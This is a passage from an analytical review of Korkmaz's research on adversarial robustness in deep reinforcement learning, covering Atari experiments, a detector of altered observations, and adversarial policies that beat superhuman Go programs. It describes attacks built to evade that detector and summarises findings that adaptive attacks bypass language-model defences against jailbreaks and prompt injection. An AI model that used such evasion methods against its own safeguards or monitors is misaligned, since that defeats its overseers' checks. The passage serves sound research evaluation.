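Both theorems show only that distorted values are possible, so the claim that robust training produces them in practice depends on the experiments. *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) introduced the main test. The agent must take the action its policy ranks second in a randomly chosen fraction of states, and it takes the action ranked first in the rest. If the ranking is good, taking the second-ranked action should lower performance relatively little. The 2026 paper adds the same test for the action ranked last, which should lower performance the most.

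Korkmaz plots the lost score, on the same scale as the impact, against the share of states with a forced action. The area under the curve summarises the result:

| Game | Second-best, robust | Second-best, standard | Worst, robust | Worst, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.241 | 0.311 |

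In all three games, taking the action that a robustly trained policy ranks worst lowers the score less than taking the one it ranks second-best. After standard training, the worst-ranked action lowers the score more, as it should, in BankHeist and RoadRunner, while in Freeway the difference is within the margin of error. The comparison within each robust policy is the most informative because it doesn't depend on two policies visiting the same states or having the same clean score.

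The results suggest that robust training partly reverses the order of the actions a policy doesn't take, whereas Korkmaz concludes that it assigns them "random values". If the values were random, taking the action ranked second would lower performance about as much, on average, as taking the one ranked last. The reversal may occur because training can reduce the penalty by lowering the value of the closest competing action, which could push a good alternative near the bottom of the ranking. Similarly, in the second theorem, the true second-best action drops to third.

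The test also has a flaw, because a Q-value covers only a single use of an action. The fairest test would force the action once and then let the policy choose. Korkmaz describes that version but reports results for forcing the action in larger shares of states, up to all of them. In Freeway, standing still for one step may barely reduce the score, but an agent that stands still at every step never crosses the road. A policy could therefore estimate the Q-values of its first and second choices correctly and still do badly when forced to repeat the second. The left end of the curves, where forced actions are rare, is better evidence than the area under them.

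Korkmaz reports in both 2021 and 2026 that the standard policy's loss in BankHeist stayed below 0.55 even when the test forced the second-best action in a large share of states, so the later result may be the earlier evidence reported again rather than an independent replication. However, the supplement extends the test to RADIAL. In RoadRunner, forcing the second-best action caused a much larger loss after RADIAL training than after standard training, while forcing the worst action caused a smaller one.

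Robust policies also gave their top actions higher Q-values than standard policies did, while earning similar scores. Korkmaz takes this as evidence of overestimation. The difference is suggestive, but the standard policy's values may be wrong too. A more direct test would compare each Q-value with the discounted reward the policy then collected.

The robust policies also had a wider gap in value between their top two actions. Earlier researchers had suggested that widening this gap would reduce overestimation, but here both the gap and overestimation increased. Korkmaz proposes that training should widen the gap only as far as it can without changing the ranking of the other actions.

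### When the order of the other actions matters

A policy that always takes its top-ranked action never uses its ranking of the others, so errors in that ranking do no direct harm. They can matter if the top action is unavailable, for instance because a safety filter blocks it or a robot's motor fails, and the system falls back on a poor second choice. The values also matter if developers continue training the policy in a new environment, or use the gap between the top two actions' values to decide when the system should ask a person for help.

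The order in which a policy ranks its actions could also affect attacks. A perturbation just large enough to displace the top-ranked action will often make the policy take the second-ranked one, and in these experiments taking that action hurt performance more after robust training. A successful attack would then do more damage, even if successful attacks were rarer.

It could also distort safety tests. Oikarinen and colleagues' stricter attack measure relies on the policy's ranking of its actions. If the policy ranks its poor actions wrongly, the measure may select an action that does less damage than another the attacker could cause. The Atari experiments don't test any of these situations, so how much the distortion would matter in deployment is unknown.

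### Whether accurate values can also be robust

Korkmaz describes the conflict between robustness and accurate values as a "fundamental trade-off". Li and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, there is no such trade-off. They call their method CAR-DQN, while Korkmaz calls it ORP. They call a policy an "optimal robust policy" if, from every state, it does at least as well under its worst attack as any other policy does under its own.

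They assume that all observations in the epsilon-ball have the same best action under the true Q-values. A policy that has learned those values will then choose that action whichever of these observations it receives, so the attack does not reduce its return. No other policy can do better, so the true Q-values are also the robust ones.

This is compatible with Korkmaz's first theorem, which applies only to linear Q-values. A more flexible function could match all four true values and still rank action 1 highest throughout the ball. If the points between $s_1$ and $s_2$ were real states, with true values on the same straight lines, the best action would change inside the ball and the assumption would fail.

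Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. If states vary continuously and the best action changes anywhere, then states close to the change have neighbours with a different best action. Li and colleagues argue that such states are rare in complex tasks. This is plausible for Atari at an epsilon of 1/255, because any moving object changes some pixels by far more than one brightness level. It is less plausible for larger epsilon-balls, or for sensors whose readings vary smoothly, such as those measuring a robot's joint angles. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption with a definition of the attacker that rules out changes to the best action. It also extends the method to simulated continuous control, but the theory still excludes the same difficult states.

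If the true Q-values are robust, we would expect standard training, which tries to approximate them, to produce robust policies. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of its policies to training on the average error. A network can be almost right on average and still have large errors in many narrow regions. These errors barely affect its normal score, but an attacker may be able to find one close to almost any state. CAR-DQN therefore searches the epsilon-ball for the observation where the Q-value of the action taken is furthest from its target, and trains the network to reduce that error.

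Li and colleagues compared policies trained on the average error with policies trained on this worst-case error. These are the scores without an attack and under PGD at 1/255:

| Game | Average error, no attack | Average error, PGD | Worst-case error, no attack | Worst-case error, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 27 | 1,356 | 1,356.5 |
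| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

Robustness to this attack barely lowered scores in normal play, and in RoadRunner the robust policy scored higher. But a policy can score well without valuing its other actions correctly. When Korkmaz ran the forced-action test on ORP, taking the second-best action again reduced performance more than it did after standard training, and taking the worst action reduced it less. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give separate areas for ORP.

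That result is harder to explain than the one for SA-DQN, because CAR-DQN has no penalty for a narrow lead and Korkmaz's second theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. CAR-DQN tries to fit the value of whichever action the agent takes, including the occasional random one. Extra training might be the cause. Li and colleagues started from a standard policy and trained it for another 4.5 million steps, with the share of random actions falling to 1%. If Korkmaz's ORP policies followed the same recipe, their networks had little new data on the actions they rarely took, and their values for those actions may have drifted. More standard training might cause the same drift. Running the forced-action test on Li and colleagues' average-error policies would help separate the effect of robust training from the effect of longer training.

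## From Atari results to evaluation standards for AI safety

A policy that loses at Pong harms nobody, so Korkmaz needs further premises to turn fragile Atari policies into a safety problem.

Part of Korkmaz's argument is that deep reinforcement learning policies are entering high-stakes uses. Korkmaz mentioned biotechnology and automated finance in 2024, and added language assistants and biomedical applications later that year. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) say that driving, financial trading and healthcare "cannot tolerate such a vulnerability". These examples show that a failure could do serious harm, but not that the failures seen in Atari occur in these fields. Korkmaz doesn't name a deployed system trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL or a similar method.

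Another premise is that people will trust a certificate too much. Korkmaz writes that it "warrants significant concern" when methods that certify robustness still leave weak points. Suppose a warehouse operator buys a robot with a "certified robust" policy, skips the lighting tests because of the label, and later installs brighter lamps that make the robot fail. The Atari results bear only on the failure. Korkmaz offers no evidence on how buyers and regulators read such labels, which is a separate empirical question. Still, this is the best of the safety arguments, because it holds even if robust training is no worse than standard training, provided people think the certificate covers more than it does.

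A drop in score is a poor measure of danger. A delivery robot that stops whenever the light changes would have an impact of 1 but might hurt no one, while one that completes 99 of 100 trips and hits a pedestrian on the remaining trip could have an impact of about 0.01.

The remaining premise is that robust training has diverted research effort. Korkmaz points to the spotlight and oral presentations these methods received at leading conferences, and warns that progress towards safety will suffer unless researchers openly discuss the methods' drawbacks. To support this premise, Korkmaz would have to show that the same effort would have achieved more elsewhere, which the experiments can't do. Work on bounded sensor errors also has some value even if it solves only that problem.

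### What "alignment" and "safety" mean here

In most AI safety research, an aligned system is one that pursues the goals its developers or users intended. Korkmaz uses the word in two other ways. In 2023, Korkmaz wrote that robust training had left policies "misaligned with human perception", meaning they react badly to changes people would barely notice. In 2026, Korkmaz called a policy misaligned if it ranks the actions it doesn't take in the wrong order.

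Korkmaz supports the second usage with neuroscience, including a 2016 brain-imaging study in which activity in one structure reflected the value of each option and predicted people's choices. This is evidence about how people decide, but it doesn't show that an artificial policy must assign accurate values to the actions it doesn't choose in order to be safe.

A policy can satisfy either the usual meaning or the 2026 one without satisfying the other. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt. Sweeping the dirt under a rug is the quickest way to earn the reward, vacuuming is slower, and doing nothing earns no reward. A policy that ranks the actions in that order has learned their values correctly, but it isn't doing what the robot's owner wanted. Another robot might always vacuum, as intended, but misjudge which of the other two actions is worse. The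 Atari experiments can't reveal the first kind of failure, because the researchers use the game score both to train the policies and to judge them.

Korkmaz also uses "safety" in more than one sense. In the phrase "fundamental trade-off between safety and alignment", it means the stable actions inside the epsilon-ball that robust training tries to impose. Yet the same paper calls the resulting policies "unsafe". Both statements can be true only if "unsafe" refers to a broader sense of safety, which Korkmaz doesn't define.

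### What Korkmaz asks for

In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz calls for tests on a wider range of changes than the epsilon-ball allows, and for more work on how to define robustness. In the later papers, Korkmaz adds that researchers should disclose the drawbacks of robust training and that developers should diagnose a policy's weaknesses before deploying it.

Korkmaz's most concrete proposal is to diagnose policies during development with RA-NLD, the method that draws a policy's shared weak points as an image. A developer could compare the images for several network designs or training algorithms. If a Pong policy were sensitive to a patch of empty background, the developer could vary that patch during training until the policy ignored it. Korkmaz proposes this repair but doesn't test it.

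Developers would have to disclose the drawbacks of each robust training method separately, because they differ between methods. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* introduces BARPO, a method that adjusts the attacker's strength during training and consistently outperforms the plain robust training it was compared with. A developer therefore can't simply cite Korkmaz's SA-DDQN results to describe the drawbacks of robust training in general.

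In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) calls for a "commonly agreed standard" of what generalization means and classifies methods by what they change: the training algorithm, the rewards, the observations, the way the environment responds to actions, or the policy's choice of action. Most of these changes can also be used to test a trained policy by applying them at every step as it runs. For example, rotating the screen changes the observations, and forcing the second-best action changes the policy's choice of action.

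The scheme specifies how to describe a test but not how large the change should be or how much loss is acceptable. Korkmaz's 2023 definition of a high-sensitivity direction includes both quantities but doesn't set a value for either. Of the 30 altered images in Korkmaz's first experiment with natural changes, a limit of 0.05 on the average perceptual distance would admit only 12, while a limit of 0.25 would admit 29. The policies lost more than half of their achievable score in all 12 of the closest cases, so the basic finding holds under the stricter limit. But two laboratories using different limits could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

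Korkmaz sets no pass marks in these papers, and the publications on Korkmaz's homepage in early 2026 don't include a standard test suite or a regulatory proposal. Korkmaz mentions new AI rules in the 2024 ICML paper but doesn't say what they should require. This work could give regulators a reason to ask what a robustness certificate covers, but they would have to write the test themselves.

### A detector tested against evasion

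Korkmaz has also built a defence with Brown-Cohen that tries to detect altered observations, since it may be impossible to make a network fully robust.

Their detector relies on a quantity $J(s)$, which is low when the policy is confident in its preferred action in state $s$. It nudges the image by a small step $\eta$, in a direction that should raise $J$, and compares the result with a straight-line prediction:

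$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\right]$$

Suppose $J$ is 0.10 and the straight line predicts 0.15 after the nudge. On an ordinary frame the actual value might be 0.12, so $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.03. On an attacked frame it might be 0.149, so $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.001. These numbers are invented, but $\mathcal{L}$ was mostly negative on ordinary frames and higher on attacked ones. The detector records the normal range of $\mathcal{L}$ during clean play, then flags any frame that falls too far outside it. Each check needs only one gradient and two runs of the network.

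The difference arises because an attacker has searched the area around one frame. If $J$ still curved sharply downwards at some point, the attacker could usually improve the attack by moving further, so the search tends to end where $J$ curves downwards less sharply. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that if the attacker minimises $J$ plus a penalty for distance and reaches a local minimum, the downward curvature of $J$ there can't exceed a limit set by the penalty. They acknowledge that real attacks don't always meet these conditions.

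A detector that catches known attacks may fail once the attacker knows about it. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore designed attacks that also tried to keep $\mathcal{L}$ low, and searched over their settings for the ones hardest to detect. The table shows the share of attacked frames detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames:

| Game | Earlier detector, Carlini–Wagner attack | New detector, Carlini–Wagner attack | New detector, attack designed to evade it |
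|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.036 | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| RoadRunner | 0.118 | 0.988 | 0.849 |
| Alien | 0.018 | 0.945 | 0.445 |
| Seaquest | 0.004 | 0.723 | 0.381 |
| Boxing | 0.016 | 0.856 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 0.028 | 0.850 | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.032 | 0.713 | 0.657 |

The new detector is far better than the earlier one, but attacks designed to evade it cut its detection rate by more than half in Alien and nearly half in Seaquest. The worst-case detection rate may be even lower, because the defenders designed the attacks themselves and considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's impact. An attacker willing to do somewhat less damage might escape detection more often.

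How much these rates matter depends on the attack. If someone alters every frame in Seaquest, the detector flags about 38 frames in 100 instead of the usual 1, which an operator would notice within seconds. An attacker who alters only a few crucial frames is much more likely to go unnoticed. False alarms are also a problem, because an agent that makes 15 decisions a second, a common rate in Atari, would trigger one about every seven seconds. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't specify what the agent should do after an alarm.

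Testing a defence against attackers who know how it works is good practice, but the test is still narrow by the standard Korkmaz set in the same year's critique of robust training. The attacks are all computed perturbations, and the theory assumes that someone has searched for a harmful image. It therefore gives no reason to expect the detector to catch changes that nobody searched for, such as a camera slipping or a lamp getting brighter.

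### When the comparison decides the result

*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) concerns the performance of learning algorithms, not their robustness, but makes a related complaint about how researchers compare them. Korkmaz argues that researchers wrongly assumed that the algorithms that perform best after long training would also perform best after short training.

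The theoretical part compares small and large models by their regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy while learning. Leaving out constants and the length of an episode, regret over $K$ episodes grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I K$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the model and $I$ measures how poorly the model can fit the task at best. The first term is the cost of learning, and the second is the cost of a model that never quite fits. Take a small model with $d = 10$ and $I = 0.05$, and a large one with $d = 50$ and $I = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes the small model has lost about 2,600 and the large one 5,100. After a million, the small model has lost about 168,000 and the large one only 57,000. Korkmaz proves that such reversals can occur when values are linear in the features.

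The experiments compare algorithms after 100,000 steps of play and after 200 million frames. After 100,000 steps, the dueling network, a design from 2016, had a median score of 0.230, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Three later algorithms with more complex models scored between 0.053 and 0.094, although such models had performed best with large budgets. By mean score, however, the dueling network was behind one of these later algorithms, at 0.292 compared with 0.311.

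Researchers working with small budgets had often left the dueling network out. DrQ, a method from 2021, adds altered training images to a dueling network, and its inventors reported an 82% gain over a version of another algorithm, Rainbow. Korkmaz puts the gain over the plain dueling network at 11%. The plain network also beat a later reimplementation of DrQ by 15%. The 82% figure may be correct for the comparison with Rainbow, but it is weak evidence of how much the altered images helped.

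Korkmaz concludes that researchers should always compare a method with the algorithm it builds on. For robust training, that rule would require comparison with a standard policy given the same amount of training, which the forced-action test on ORP lacks. Korkmaz also criticises the 100,000-step benchmark because its creators chose games on which particular algorithms did well. Korkmaz's own comparison of robust and standard policies under all six natural changes raises a similar worry, because it covered only BankHeist and Pong.

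### Opponents, Go programs and language models

Other safety researchers have found failures outside the epsilon-ball without altering any images. In *Adversarial Policies*, which Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to beat existing policies in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The opponents could affect their victims only by moving their own bodies, and they trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victims had. They often won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the victim's play rather than by playing the game well. Further training taught victims to beat a particular opponent, but a newly trained one could beat them again.

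The same weakness appeared in much stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. Human experts could also learn the strategy and win with it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

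In some respects, the Go results support Korkmaz's general point better than the Atari results do. The Go programs were among the best in the world, and the board positions were real, so nobody can dismiss the failures as the result of a corrupted image. But the Go results don't support the claim that standard training is safer, because the original KataGo had no special defence and lost almost every game.

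Evaluations of language models show a similar pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences meant to stop people from bypassing a model's safety rules or hijacking it through text it reads. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

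Like Korkmaz, Nasr and colleagues conclude that narrow tests overstate robustness. But Korkmaz objects that the usual threat model gives the attacker too much knowledge and computing power, while Nasr and colleagues think evaluators should assume a capable attacker who knows the defence and has time to adapt. Both can be right about their own cases, because a person trying to misuse a language model adapts to its weaknesses, whereas the lighting around a robot doesn't. A developer whose system faces both environmental changes and adaptive attackers would need both kinds of test.

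Much of the Atari evidence has no direct counterpart in language models. Text has no brightness to shift by one level, and methods for training models to refuse harmful requests don't generally use SA-DQN's penalty on Q-values. A chatbot chooses among far more replies than an Atari agent has actions, so the finding that robust training disrupts an agent's ranking of the few actions it rejects may not apply. Testing whether Korkmaz's concern extends to language models would require experiments on them.
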